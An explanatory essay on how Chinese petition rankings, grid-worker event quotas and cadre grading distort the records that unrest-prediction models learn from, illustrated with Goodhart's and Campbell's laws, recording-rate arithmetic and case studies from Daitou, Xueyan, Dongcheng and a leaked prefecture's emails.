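# How state AI systems go wrong when they are built to lower measured unrest

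## What these systems predict and how a target can be wrong

Governments use risk-prediction systems to estimate where protests, petitions, disputes and crimes will happen, or who will take part in them. These systems search past records for patterns that tended to come before such events, then use those patterns to score a place, a person or a period of time. Police, neighbourhood staff or social workers then act on the score. China gathers records for this purpose on a very large scale. Cities in the United States and elsewhere have run narrower systems, mostly for crime.

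Each of these systems tracks unrest through a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. For example, the number of petitions in a county might stand in for how aggrieved its residents are. A specification failure occurs when a system does what its stated target rewards, but this differs from what people meant the target to achieve. It can happen even when the software works perfectly. A county that aims to reduce petitions can meet its target whether its officials settle the disputes or keep the petitioners at home.

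### Stability maintenance and the grid

Stability maintenance (*weiwen*) is the Chinese party-state's work of preventing protest, disorder and open dispute. Trevaskes and Lin (2024), in *Integrating Stability Maintenance into Comprehensive Governance*, associate the name with Hu Jintao's leadership from 2002 to 2012 and describe the work of that period as largely reactive. Xi Jinping's leadership prefers the name "Safe China" for a wider programme that combines policing with welfare services, mediation and data collection to try to prevent trouble before it starts. Lower levels of government still use the older name. For example, a 2019 official account of Chengdu's public-order centre lists stability maintenance among the centre's jobs, along with receiving petitions and analysing data.

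Much of the raw information comes from grid governance, which divides towns and cities into small areas, each with staff who watch and serve it. Beijing and Ningbo began trials in 2003, and Trevaskes and Lin date the first established system to Beijing in 2004. City managers wanted to track physical "components", such as street lamps and manhole covers, on a digital map with cells of ten thousand square metres, and the early grids had little to do with protest. *网格化与基层社会治理*, a 2024 article from Beijing Normal University by 朱 and 崔 on grids and grassroots government, divides the history into four phases: city management until 2009, a spread into social governance from 2010 to 2013, consolidation until 2019, and a settled network of community grids since 2020. The party leadership endorsed grid management at a plenum in 2013, and grids now cover nearly the whole country, including villages.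 As they spread, they also came to handle "events", such as burst pipes and quarrels between neighbours. Beijing and Shanghai issued rules for supervising and grading grid management as early as 2006.

A typical urban grid holds 300 to 500 households. Its grid worker patrols it and reports incidents and information through an app. Trevaskes and Lin put the number of grid workers at 4.5 million, while 朱 and 崔 put it at more than a million, based partly on the national standard of one full-time worker per grid. China has a little under 500 million households, so that standard would require between 1 and 1.6 million workers, and the larger figure probably includes volunteers and part-timers. Most places cannot afford full-time grid workers and have ordinary community staff do the work alongside their other duties.

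The worker uploads the report to a local command centre. If the behaviour looks serious enough to cause instability, staff there pass the report to a larger public-order centre. The country had some 583,000 of these larger centres by mid-2022. Analysts there can merge the report with other data on the same person or household and, when they think it necessary, send the result back down for grid workers, officials or police to investigate.

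The system may not yet work as designed. Trevaskes and Lin, who draw heavily on regulations and official accounts, call it all-embracing in ambition "if not yet in reality". 朱 and 崔 support the grid and credit it with faster responses, better cooperation between departments and a shorter path from a resident's complaint to the office responsible. But they also count at least six kinds of department that run grids in different places, find that some workers' duties remain unsettled, and report that some areas have built integrated platforms while others have only put up a large display screen. These inconsistencies affect any model trained on grid data.

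### Petitions, mass incidents and the grading of officials

A petition is a complaint made to a government office by letter, in person or online under the letters-and-visits system (*xinfang*). People petition over seized land, unpaid wages, demolished homes, police conduct and court rulings. The office that receives the complaint usually has no power to decide it and refers it to the body responsible, which may be the one that caused the grievance.

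"Mass incident" is the official Chinese term for protests, strikes, riots and other collective action. It covers quiet sit-ins as well as protests where police cars are burned, and someone has to decide whether twenty people at a factory gate count as one. A "key person" is someone on a police or local government watch list, which can include petitioners. Chinese police were already watching "target populations" in the 1980s.

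Officials have a personal interest in all these numbers because of cadre evaluation, in which the level above scores them against targets and the scores affect their pay and promotion. *公共部门绩效评估中的博弈行为* (李, 2021), a review of research on how public bodies game their assessments, traces the Chinese system of numerical grading to the 1980s. A superior who cannot watch subordinates closely breaks the organisation's aims into measurable indicators, weights them by importance, and rewards or punishes subordinates on the result. Some targets carry a "one-vote veto", which means that failing one of them cancels good marks everywhere else. Where order is among the targets, officials' careers depend on counts of petitions or incidents that their own subordinates compile.

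### Where a model gets its target

Suppose a district government wants to predict which housing blocks will have serious disputes next month. It has no record of serious disputes, only a log of incidents that grid workers entered through the app. A developer uses the log to create a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model will predict. For each past month, a block gets a 1 if the log shows a dispute there and a 0 if it doesn't. The developer then chooses inputs, perhaps earlier disputes, rent arrears and calls to the council. An algorithm adjusts the weight on each input until the model's scores fit the 1s and 0s as closely as possible. The developer tests the scores on months that the algorithm didn't use. If they predict those months well, the district starts using them with a rule, such as visiting every block that scores above 0.7.

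A system can be wrong even if every step after the choice of label goes well, because the same log is used to train and check it. A dispute that nobody logged counts as a 0, so a model that predicts calm there is scored as correct. Suppose 100 wage disputes and 100 complaints about local officials arise in a year, and grid workers log 60 of the wage disputes and 10 of the complaints. A model trained on the log will treat wage disputes as six times as common as the complaints, and next year's log will match if the workers' habits don't change. High accuracy on such a test is good evidence that the model predicts what workers log, but rather weak evidence that it predicts what happens in the district.

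The rule for acting on a score also matters, because the same score can lead to a visit from a mediator or a police officer. A mistaken detention does far more harm than a mistaken visit from a mediator, which takes up somebody's afternoon, but an accuracy figure counts both errors equally unless someone decides to weight them differently.

### Real number times recording rate

One piece of arithmetic runs through all of this. The recording rate is the share of real incidents or grievances that enter the official record, and so:

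recorded count = real number × recording rate

With 100 grievances and a recording rate of 0.6, the record holds 60. Suppose that a year later it holds 30. Officials may have resolved half of the grievances (50 × 0.6 = 30), or they may have resolved none while the recording rate halved (100 × 0.3 = 30). The number of grievances may even have grown by a fifth while the recording rate fell to 0.25 (120 × 0.25 = 30). Nobody can tell these cases apart from the count alone, including officials one level up, and neither can any model trained on the record. Doing so requires a second measurement, either of the actual number of grievances or of the recording rate, preferably by someone with no stake in the result.

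Such second measurements sometimes exist. 李 describes work by Serrato and colleagues on birth control, which was a graded target for decades. They compared the population growth that Chinese cities reported, 7.7 per thousand, with growth estimated from the national census, 8.3 per thousand. Ordinary error could explain a gap of that size, but it would not explain why the gap in the birth figures narrowed in the year before an audit.

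Workplace deaths are a harder case in the same review. After the one-vote veto began to apply to safety targets, provinces became much less likely to exceed their ceiling on deaths, which 李 takes as a sign that the grading prevented accidents. Fisman and Wang, who ran the analysis, also found a break in reported deaths right at the ceiling, as one would expect if officials had adjusted the figures to stay under it. Officials may well have both prevented accidents and adjusted figures, and the drop in exceedances alone can't show how much each contributed.

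The relation is simplified in two ways. It has no term for invented entries, which a quota for reports can easily produce. It also depends on a fixed unit of counting. An official who merges five similar complaints into one file lowers the count by four without removing any complainant from the record.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two well-known laws describe what happens to a measure once people use it to guide decisions. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) describes the older one, Goodhart's law, as a joke at his own expense. Around 1970 he was an economist at the Bank of England, helping to estimate how much money people would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relation looked stable, and the Bank used that stability as one argument for dropping direct limits on lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates. Within a couple of years the relation had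 broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, though it held for a narrower one. Goodhart's explanation is that the reform itself led banks to compete for deposits by offering better rates. In other countries too, the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for whichever measure the central bank had chosen as its guide.

Goodhart put the observation in a jocular footnote to a paper for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. In that paper, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), he calls the British experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". The standard wording, which Goodhart (2006) repeats, is that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". Most people know a shorter version from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to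 be a good measure.

The original wording fits prediction models better than the short one because a trained model is a set of observed regularities. Suppose people who buy train tickets to the capital just before a big political meeting often turn out to be petitioners. Police start stopping them at the station, so the next petitioners go by car. Ticket purchases then no longer predict petitioning, even though no official has altered any figures.

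Campbell's law is about institutions. Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, wrote in the 1970s that the more weight a quantitative social indicator carries in decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second effect is more worrying. Campbell's example was American police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solve. Some made the rate inaccurate by not recording complaints until they had solved them. The pressure also distorted the justice process, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to many old unsolved burglaries, some of which he probably hadn't committed.

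Neither law shows that numerical targets are useless. 李, who thinks research keeps confirming Campbell's pessimism, also reports a meta-analysis by Gerrish of 49 studies, which found a small positive correlation of 0.03 between performance measurement and the performance of public bodies. English hospitals had a target of seeing emergency patients within four hours, and a large study of attendance data found that they met it. But some hospitals also kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them in time. A target can improve a service and corrupt its own measure in the same year, and people who defend or attack a system often recognize only one of these effects.

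### Four ways for a target to fail

The simplest failure is a proxy that measures the wrong thing, which can happen even when everyone is honest. Petition totals, for example, count the people who thought petitioning was worth the trouble. If an office starts answering its letters properly, it may well receive more of them, and a model that uses petitions as its label would then show rising risk where government had improved. Even perfect records would not correct this error, so someone has to choose a different label.

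Gaming comes from the people being graded on a measure. 李 defines it as conduct that interferes with an assessment and makes reported performance diverge from real performance. Xu's 2018 study, which the review covers, looked at Chinese police who were ordered to raise arrests and the clearance rate and reduce the number of filed cases. Some refused to open cases at all. Other stations, short of their detention quota, detained people for trivial offences. A few traded surplus arrests for surplus detentions with a neighbouring station so that both would pass. A researcher who had long served in the English police reports that officers there have also refused to log crimes or merged separate ones. The direction of the error depends on the target, so a model trained on these records will take in both inflated detention counts and case counts that are too low.

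A feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data it later learns from, can arise even when everyone involved is honest. A high score sends a grid worker to a building more often, the worker sees more and logs more, and the extra entries push the next score higher. The loop can also lower scores. If a mediator's visit heads off a dispute, the log shows a 0 where the model had predicted trouble, and retraining makes the model treat the same warning signs as harmless. Trevaskes and Lin report that Chinese planners speak approvingly of "closing the information loop" between grid workers, public-order centres and surveillance. Such a design could allow scores to affect the data behind later scores, but the design alone doesn't show that this has happened.

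Signal suppression means lowering a measure by stopping people from reporting or officials from recording. In the relation above, the recording rate falls while the real number stays the same. A police station that refuses to open a case is both suppressing and gaming, but either can happen alone. The stations that traded quotas gamed a number without silencing anyone, and people may stay silent because they saw what happened to the last person who complained, even if no official manipulates the figures. Suppression is perhaps the worst of the four for a prediction system, because a district where people are afraid to complain can produce the same records as one where they are content.

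The provincial Safe China regulations that Trevaskes and Lin examined call for mediating and resolving disputes and for better local services. By those stated aims, an unresolved grievance that has dropped out of the record is a failure. But the regulations also all make political security, which includes the security of the regime, the principal task, so silence may be what the government wants, in which case suppression is the system working. Even a government that cared only about control would have reason to worry, because it would be looking for the next protest in a record from which local officials had removed the people most likely to take part.

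### Crime forecasts as a comparison

Police departments that forecast crime also measure order by recorded incidents. They train models on reported crimes or arrests to predict burglaries or shootings, and their own officers write much of that record. The share of crimes that gets recorded varies greatly by offence. Police learn of nearly every killing, but they record drug possession mostly where officers look for it, so a forecast of drug arrests is largely a forecast of police activity.

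Crime forecasts are especially useful for comparison because outsiders have evaluated some of them publicly. Researchers have had access to the records of several American cities, and in some places to the scores. Victim surveys, which ask households about crimes whether or not they told the police, provide the kind of second measurement that the relation requires. Outsiders seldom get anything comparable for grievances in a Chinese county. The comparison is limited because a police officer in an American city does not work under a one-vote veto, and a burglary victim risks less by reporting than a petitioner does by complaining about the county government. Problems in the crime data are therefore plausible in the Chinese systems too, but their size there could be quite different.

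## Petition counts as a measure of local order in China

The State Bureau of Letters and Visits, China's national petition office, registered almost 60% more petitions in the summer of 2003 than a year earlier, as more people came to Beijing with complaints about their local governments. The number grew by another 58% in 2004. Li, Liu and O'Brien (2012), in *Petitioning Beijing*, interviewed 30 petitioners and six police officers and local officials to find out why. Petitioning looked safer and more likely to work because Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao had just taken office and were presenting themselves as being on the side of ordinary people, and the government had abolished a detention system that police had used to send people home. The researchers doubt that local injustice had suddenly grown worse. The count could therefore rise because petitioners had become more hopeful, even before local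 officials had much reason to tamper with it.

### How a table in Beijing reached the counties

The new leaders tolerated the crowds at first. The prescribed procedure rarely resolved petitioners' complaints, and some began climbing lamp posts in Tiananmen Square or pretending to storm government gates, which officials called "non-normal" petitioning. In September 2004 the authorities opened Majialou, a holding centre in suburban Beijing. Police took non-normal petitioners there, staff registered them, and their home governments had to send someone to fetch them. A central committee began issuing a monthly table that ranked the provinces by how many such cases Majialou had registered. Li and colleagues date the first tables to late 2004, while Caixin's *Papering over the Cracks* (2013) dates the system to 2005.

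A poor ranking in the table had little effect on a provincial leader's current evaluation, but it could hurt their chances of promotion. Nearly every province therefore began ranking its own prefectures (the level between province and county), and the prefectures put pressure on the counties. In 2006, central directives made control of non-normal petitioning a "hard target", with penalties ranging from a lost bonus to dismissal and prosecution. Some places also applied a one-vote veto to it.

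The veto matters because petition work counted for very little as an ordinary scored item. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen 2018) examines promotion criteria from several provinces and gives an example in which managing petitions earned 5 of 350 points, half as many as economic growth.

It is unclear how often the veto blocked a promotion. Dui Hua, an American human rights foundation, says that a single petitioner registering in Beijing could seriously damage an official's prospects. Li and colleagues found no official who had failed an appraisal over one petitioner, but they did find that a provincial committee in Hebei had reprimanded six county officials by name for not turning up to report on their petitioners. The threat of the veto may have influenced officials more than its actual use.

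### From settling a case to deleting it

Some local officials did try to settle cases. One Hebei county party secretary called a meeting with farmers who had gone to Beijing to complain about embezzlement, had the village party secretary read out a letter of resignation, and ordered him to keep quiet while the farmers berated him. Many disputes were harder to settle. Some were decades old, and others involved officials in another province. In Jilin, a man tried to recover 20,000 yuan that his mother had paid for retirement insurance after officials misled her. The city government admitted that his claim was not unreasonable but refused to pay, because tens of thousands of other retired workers could have made the same claim.

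Paying one person was quicker if nobody else was likely to ask for money. Officials usually threatened the petitioner first, then offered some money as "poverty relief" in return for a promise to stop. This could end a petition without anyone looking into the complaint, and some people learned that officials would pay to keep them from going to Beijing. One army veteran had injured his legs falling off a roof while spying on women in a shower room. He claimed that he had been injured on duty, and threatened to leave for Beijing whenever he needed money.

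Interception did not require petitioners' agreement. At politically sensitive times, some local governments watched petitioners' homes around the clock, had police check passengers at railway and bus stations, and kept staff in Beijing to catch anyone who got through. Retrievers, the people sent to bring petitioners back, sometimes posed as petitioners and picked out people from their own area by accent.

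Retrievers often held petitioners in "black jails", many of them in the basements of local governments' liaison offices in Beijing. Some paid retrievers from other provinces to beat the petitioners, so that the victims would not recognize their attackers and sue. Back home, authorities sent persistent petitioners to "legal education schools", mental hospitals and labour camps. Courts occasionally punished the jailers. Shine's *Make your plea*, a Shanghai newspaper report from 2013, says that ten people went to prison that February for illegally detaining petitioners from Henan. It also says that Tang Hui was sentenced to 18 months in a labour camp in 2012 for petitioning over the case of her daughter, who had been raped and forced into prostitution at the age of 11. The authorities released Tang eight days later under media pressure. Her home city, Yongzhou, had warned its counties and villages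 that they would lose points if complaints reached the city or Beijing.

If a petitioner registered anyway, officials could bribe staff at the national office or at Majialou to delete the entry before it became a permanent record. They also bribed Beijing police to take petitioners straight to a liaison office, so that Majialou never registered them. Police officers said the price was between 2,000 and 40,000 yuan per petitioner. Two county officials in Henan told their subordinates that cancelling a registration cost money, but leaving it in place meant "a political loss".

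When officials intercept or detain petitioners, or delete petitions from the register, a smaller share of petitions is recorded but the grievances remain unresolved. Police software trained on that register to predict petitioning would have the same gaps.

The pressure lowered the numbers. Registered petitions first fell in the last quarter of 2006, and petitioners and police estimated that about two-thirds fewer petitioners were living in Beijing by the end of 2008 than in 2004. Deleting records could not have reduced the number living there, so people had left or stopped coming. Their absence is weak evidence that the disputes in their home counties had been settled, and Li and colleagues attribute the lower numbers mostly to repression and sabotage of the register.

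### Why the same target encouraged people to escalate

The legal scholar Carl Minzner argued in *Riots and Coverups* (2009) that Beijing's use of targets like these to control local officials is counterproductive, because it gives officials a reason to hide trouble and citizens a reason to make more of it. A superior in the provincial capital usually can't tell whether a complaint about land is justified, but can see how many people came and how far they travelled, and punishes the county on that basis. County officials then care more about the size of a petition than about its merits. A farmer with a strong case who petitions alone can wait for years, but could endanger an official's career by bringing forty neighbours to the provincial government.

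Many petitioners seem to understand this. China Daily (2014) cites a survey at the national petition office in which 88.5% of petitioners said they wanted to put pressure on their local authorities and 90.5% said they wanted the central authorities to know about their problem. Li and colleagues also cite a study of 644 cases by the political scientist Xi Chen, in which petitioning at a high level made a "procedurally effective response" 13.8 times more likely. I would treat the exact figure with caution, because people with strong cases or unusual stamina are probably more likely to petition at a high level. A procedurally effective response may also fall well short of a solution. But even a much smaller advantage would be a good reason to petition at a high level.

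Hiding complaints can also lead to new ones. One man from Henan accepted compensation and signed an agreement to stop petitioning, then petitioned again, this time over how officials had treated him during his first attempt.

The case for the rankings was reasonable in theory. Wu Cunrong, the party secretary of Hefei, said that publishing the numbers would push officials to resolve matters within their power. It probably did in some cases, since Li and colleagues describe a few officials who worked hard on complaints once under pressure. Nobody seems to have measured how often officials resolved complaints and how often they detained petitioners instead.

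It is also unclear how much the central government minded. Nicholas Bequelin of Human Rights Watch, quoted by China Digital Times, said in summary that Beijing was telling local officials it did not want their petitioners in the capital and did not want to know how officials kept them away. If he is right, the interceptions were close to what the leadership had asked for, and only the bribery of its record-keepers clearly worked against it.

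### The end of the national ranking

The national table seems to have ended in March 2013. The South China Morning Post's *Controversial list of 'illegal' petitioners is halted* says that the petition bureau was ordered to stop compiling it after the new leadership took office that month. Some accounts give November instead, because the *Beijing News* reported the abolition on 11 November and other outlets described it as a plan.

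Petition officials welcomed the change. Seed Daily quoted one deputy chief of a provincial office as saying that it had "really cut down on the pressure at work" and that lower-level governments had begun to concentrate on resolving cases. This is encouraging, although the official had been graded under the old system.

Local rankings did not necessarily stop. Wu was defending a new ranking that Hefei planned to start on 1 June 2013, weeks after newspapers reported the end of the national one. According to a newspaper column translated by Dui Hua, officials from the two worst counties or districts each month would be "invited to tea", a euphemism for a disciplinary talk. After two months in a row they would meet the city party secretary, and after three the people responsible could lose their posts.

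It is unclear whether the central government stopped grading officials on petitions. A report in late 2013 said that it would, and that Zhejiang and Jiangsu were running pilots, but the guidelines issued in February 2014 left this out, according to the researcher Samantha Hoffman, quoted in China Digital Times. In April 2014, new rules ended people's right to bypass local governments and take complaints directly to Beijing, according to The Guardian's *China will attempt to transform petitioning system, says state media* (2014). Such a rule lowers the number of petitions that the central government accepts, whether or not the disputes are resolved.

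Yao Wenhui, the columnist whom Dui Hua translated, doubted that abolishing rankings would be enough. Most petitions are about conflicts with local governments, so local officials would want to stop them even if nobody counted them.

### What one prefecture kept from its province

Pan and Chen tested something close to Yao's point with data from 2014, when the national table no longer existed. In December of that year, somebody leaked the emails of a propaganda department in a south-central Chinese prefecture that they call J. Prefecture. The department's jobs included monitoring online complaints and reporting them to the province. It wrote regular summaries, some for provincial leaders and others for internal use, so Pan and Chen could compare what the prefecture knew with what it passed on.

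The summaries from January to November 2014 contained 1,412 complaints, excluding exact duplicates. The department sent 590 of them to the province. Pan and Chen read each complaint and coded whether it accused the prefecture or one of its counties of wrongdoing, such as embezzlement or violence. They also noted the counties where at least two of the prefecture's top leaders had been born or worked.

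| Complaint | Found by the prefecture | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses the prefecture | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Accuses a county with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Accuses any other county | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| All complaints | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |

(The article's text gives the first share as 31%, but its counts come to 22%.) A provincial official who read only these reports would have thought that the connected and unconnected counties attracted about the same number of accusations, 71 and 68. The prefecture had found 187 for the connected counties and 136 for the unconnected ones.

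Pan and Chen controlled for factors that might innocently explain the department's choices: whether a complaint was about a common problem, how many people it affected, how negative it was, whether the writer had first-hand experience, whether the province would hear of it anyway, and whether the matter was the province's job. Accusations against the prefecture were still 21 percentage points less likely to be reported to the province. The effect of ties to a county was smaller, at 11 points, and the statistical evidence for it is rather weak.

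Two of the control variables seem to me at least as important for anticipating unrest. Complaints affecting more than one household were 46 points less likely to reach the province than those affecting only one, and the most negative complaints were 51 points less likely to do so than the most positive. Shared, angry grievances are the most likely to end in protest. I would treat the first figure with some caution because only about 5% of the complaints concerned a single household.

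The department did this almost entirely by omitting information. The prefecture censored accusations on websites it ran, but most were on sites it didn't control and stayed public. The province could have found them, but provincial governments still relied mainly on reports from the level below. One complaint that the department didn't report to the province alleged that about ten city management officers had beaten residents outside a building where officials were holding a conference on petitions and social stability.

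The evidence comes from one prefecture, and the emails leave out phone calls and conversations. Pan and Chen also could not check whether the accusations were true. Still, J. Prefecture's economy and its leaders' career incentives were unremarkable. The complaints were online posts, not formal petitions, but prefectural petition offices also answer mainly to the prefecture's leaders, so they have similar reasons to be selective in what they report.

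### Faster replies in a city district

In 2014 the central government formally asked for an online petition system, partly to make it easier to supervise the officials who handled complaints. Hu, Gong and Zhao (2025), in *Mechanical Responsiveness*, studied the system in a district of about 1.12 million people that they call F District. They analysed 861 petitions from the district's website from 2022 to 2024, and interviewed 28 petition officials, 22 petitioners, and 14 judicial staff and academic experts. They also read internal documents on how officials were graded.

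Besides the number of petitions, the grading now covers how promptly officials handle cases, how many online petitions get a response, how satisfied the public is, repeat petitions, and any case handled so badly that it causes a major collective incident. The district also has an app modelled on food delivery. A resident scans a code and describes the problem, and the software classifies it and forwards it to the office responsible. Officials must reply within seven days or face discipline. Online petitions rose from about a third of the district's total in 2019 to almost 70% in 2023.

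The system is faster, and it works well for simple matters. A parent who asked how to get health insurance for a newborn received full instructions. When someone reported rubbish on a riverbank, officials inspected the site and had it cleared, and the petition office reported back within seven days.

Officials resolved harder problems less often. The district's annual completion rate was 91%, but officials resolved only 32.4% of environmental complaints, the largest category. These figures cover different sets of petitions, so they are only roughly comparable, but a petition official whom the study calls Mr Zhang explained why completion would exceed resolution. A petition counts as complete once the office has told the petitioner the outcome. If a demand has no legal basis, or there is no money to meet it, staff still reply on time, but he said "we can only do it perfunctorily". When residents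 asked the government to dismantle chemical plants that were giving off toxic gas, the reply was about a suspended housing project for villagers.

The resolution rate for all petitions may well be lower than the rate for those on the website, because the district publishes only cases that are not sensitive, personal or closely related to collective action. Relocation disputes rarely appear there. Offices were also assessed on whether they posted at least 30% of their petitions, and postings dropped sharply from January 2024, when this target was removed from the assessment.

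Hu and colleagues found that skip-level petitions, which people take over the heads of local officials, increased after the app arrived, even as the district petition office's response rate rose. The office could not improve this measure by replying quickly. Hu and colleagues give no figure for the increase and can't show that the app caused it, but it is hard to reconcile with the district resolving most of its serious disputes. The office's top leaders were nevertheless promoted in early 2024, after national media had praised the app.

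### What the centre can still learn from petitions

There is a good case for collecting petitions anyway. A central government's own monitors may collude with the officials they watch, but an ordinary person with a grievance has little reason to do so. Despite what they found missing, Pan and Chen say their results are compatible with evidence that complaints expose corruption and lead to punishment. They cite work by Qin, Strömberg and Wu showing that posts on the social media site Weibo that mentioned officials' names and corruption predicted later corruption charges. The national petition office reportedly estimated that 80% of petitioners were reasonable. Hu and colleagues say online petitions also give people a peaceful outlet and some time to cool down.

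Most of this value is in the content of petitions, which a monthly total leaves out. In September 2004, four men from Hanyuan county in Sichuan spent nearly two weeks in Beijing with a complaint about compensation for people displaced by a dam. They visited 23 ministries, and only one responded formally, saying that the matter was outside its jurisdiction. Their trip would have added only a handful of entries to any count of petitions. After returning home, they launched a large protest that turned violent and unsettled the province for weeks.

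Officials in F District did better in June 2023, when more than 30 construction workers petitioned over unpaid wages. The petition office investigated and found that the site's owner owed money to more than 130 workers. Police, court and petition staff then worked together on the case, and the owner agreed to pay within ten days. One worker wanted his money in five days. When the receptionist told him he would have to wait, he complained about her to the district's disciplinary commission. Her superiors reprimanded her and used her case as a warning to other staff. She told Hu and colleagues that she had learned to be "cold and neutral" with petitioners.

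## Event quotas for neighbourhood grid workers

Petition rankings gave local officials a reason to keep complaints out of the record. Many grid workers are under the opposite pressure, because their superiors mark them down for reporting too little. Requiring a minimum number of reports is reasonable, since staff in a town office can't see whether a worker is walking round the grid or sitting at home, and workers may avoid reporting trouble because they would have to write it up and perhaps deal with it. But a quota also means that workers have to file reports in months when very little happens.

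### Daitou's scoring rules

Daitou is a town in Liyang, Jiangsu province, with 28 basic grids. In July 2019 its government introduced trial rules for scoring the grids every quarter out of 100 points (溧阳市埭头镇人民政府, 2019). Each grid's chief and worker must find and deal with at least two valid events per workday, and at least 60 per month. An event is valid if the entry has a detailed description and a photograph. In a month with 21 workdays, the daily minimum adds up to only 42 events, so meeting the monthly minimum takes nearly three per workday. Each grid must also report at least five disputes a month, and at least 10% of a quarter's events must concern public security.

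It is not entirely clear from the wording whether the 60 events apply to the grid as a whole or to the chief and the worker separately. The town must produce 28 × 60 = 1,680 events a month if the quota is per grid, or 3,360 if it is per person. The minimum for disputes is clearly per grid, which makes 28 × 5 = 140 disputes a month. These totals stay the same regardless of how many events and disputes actually occur in Daitou.

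The penalties are as follows:

| Failing | Points lost | Maximum loss per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| One missing event | 0.5 | 20 |
| One unreported major dispute | 1 | 15, shared with the row below |
| One group petition or disturbance blamed on poor screening or late reporting | 2 | 15, shared with the row above |

A grid therefore loses as many points for four missing events as for one group petition, and as many for two missing events as for a major dispute that nobody reported. A grid that falls 40 events short of its quarterly quota of 180 loses all 20 points for event reporting, which is more than it could lose under the disputes heading, however many group petitions there were. This comparison is a little unfair to the town, because officials also trace who was responsible for an unreported dispute, and a worker blamed for a group petition may suffer in ways that the scoring leaves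 out. But group petitions are rare, and the worker has to think about the event quota every day.

The quota also favours small matters, since it counts events that the chief and worker found and handled themselves. A dispute that needs a court or a county department doesn't fit that description.

If a grid's population records stay the same for a month, assessors treat the work as not done and deduct points at their discretion, even though a small village may have had no births, deaths or moves. Each village's score is the average of its grids' scores. The top two villages each quarter win 10,000 yuan, the next two 6,000 and the next two 5,000, while the party secretary of the lowest-scoring village may have to make a formal statement of commitment.

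### What a model would learn from the log

Daitou's rules don't mention a prediction model, but suppose a developer used a log like this one to predict next month's disputes. Take two imaginary grids. The quiet one has a single real dispute a month, so its worker logs that and invents four more. The busy one has twelve. Its worker logs five and stops, because further entries would bring more work and no more points. The relation between real and recorded numbers now needs a term for invented entries:

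recorded count = real number × recording rate + invented entries

This gives 1 × 1 + 4 = 5 for the quiet grid and 12 × 5/12 + 0 = 5 for the busy grid. A model trained on the log would predict five disputes for each grid, and its predictions would match the log every month. If the label were whether a dispute had occurred, every grid would get a 1 every month. The model would then score 100% in testing and be useless for deciding where to send a mediator.

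The quota can hide changes within a grid as well as differences between grids. Suppose a factory in the quiet grid stops paying its workers, and real disputes rise from one a month to five. The log still shows five, because the grid worker had been inventing four to meet the quota. If the worker in the busy grid logged all twelve disputes, the model could at least distinguish the two grids, but it would still miss any change below the minimum.

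An algorithm would probably still find patterns in such a log, but they would come from how workers fill in the app. Entries might bunch at the end of the month, when workers are catching up, or be more numerous where a worker is unusually diligent. Similarly, if workers file just enough public-security events to meet the required share, the model will learn that about a tenth of events in every part of town concern public security.

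### Five items a day in Xueyan

Xueyan, a town in Wujin district, also in Jiangsu, set a minimum of five items per grid per workday in its 2020 rules, or about 105 in a month with 21 workdays (雪堰镇, 2020). A developer who combined the two towns' logs could easily build a model that rated Xueyan as 75% more troubled than Daitou.

Xueyan's rules protect better against padding. The number of items counts for only 10 of 100 points, while 5 points are deducted for concealing, missing or delaying the report of one major dispute. Inspectors make undercover checks, and an outside organisation surveys residents, whose satisfaction counts for 15 points. At least 20% of items must also be valuable enough to pass up to the town or higher, such as leads about disputes, safety risks or pollution.

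Combined with the quota, that last requirement can make a village lose more points when its worker files more items. Suppose a village has one grid, whose worker files 105 items a month, including 10 leads for the town. Leads make up 9.5% of the total, so the village loses 10.5 points, one for each percentage point below 20. If the worker filed only 50 items, the same 10 leads would make up 20%, and the village would instead lose about 5 points for low volume. The worker could also avoid both penalties by still filing 105 items but passing 11 trivial ones up to the town as leads. Villages whose grids are most often labelled "snail grid" lose up to 5 more points at the end of the year.

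### Fewer problems in Dongcheng

Officials in Beijing have also pushed for lower numbers. Dongcheng district (东城区), where city managers pioneered the grid, scores its 17 streets, the level of government below the district, every month. In a February report, apparently from 2024, the district gave Yongdingmenwai street a C. The street's handling of cases had improved, but workers were finding so many problems each day that some cases still ran late. The district told the street to act earlier and reduce the number of problems. A street can lower that number by clearing rubbish sooner or by logging less of it.

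The contrast with Daitou is imperfect, because one of the eleven parts of Dongcheng's assessment ranks streets higher for reporting more cases. In this "small loop" category, Dongzhimen street reported 8,141 cases and Donghuashi street 112, though they have almost the same number of residents (47,000 and 48,000). Residents' complaints about city management differed much less, at 53 and 28. Dongzhimen may well be untidier, but most of the 73-fold gap in reports probably comes from how hard each street tried to find and report cases. They were the only two streets in the district to receive an A overall.

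Dongcheng has some defences against padding. If the five most common kinds of case make up more than 60% of a street's reports, the excess doesn't count. Inspectors also check a sample of cases. Jingshan street reported 1,643 cases, but only 37% of those sampled passed. Donghuashi's pass rate was 4%, but this may partly reflect a shortage of cases, because the published rates are all consistent with a sample of 380 per street and Donghuashi filed fewer than that.

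Most of these cases concern rubbish, parking and broken paving, so they are weak evidence about unrest. But Dongcheng's officials called the grid a success because formal complaints and petitions fell markedly and the district had a low rate of public-security incidents, according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news outlet. They may be right, but both measures count only what was recorded, so a low recording rate could also explain the figures.

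### How workers fill a quota

On 15 June 2017, a grid worker in one of China's largest cities opened a computer folder of photographs labelled as that month's 88 small events. The worker met the day's quota by uploading four of them, including one of shared bicycles blocking a pavement and one of a heap of fallen leaves. After using all 88, the worker swapped folders with a colleague and began again. 黄 and 丁 (2022) describe this in *基层治理结构与政府数据治理*, a study of one district where one of them took part in grid work for about eight months. The bicycles and leaves were presumably real, but their logged dates were wrong and, after the swap, their logged locations may have been wrong too.

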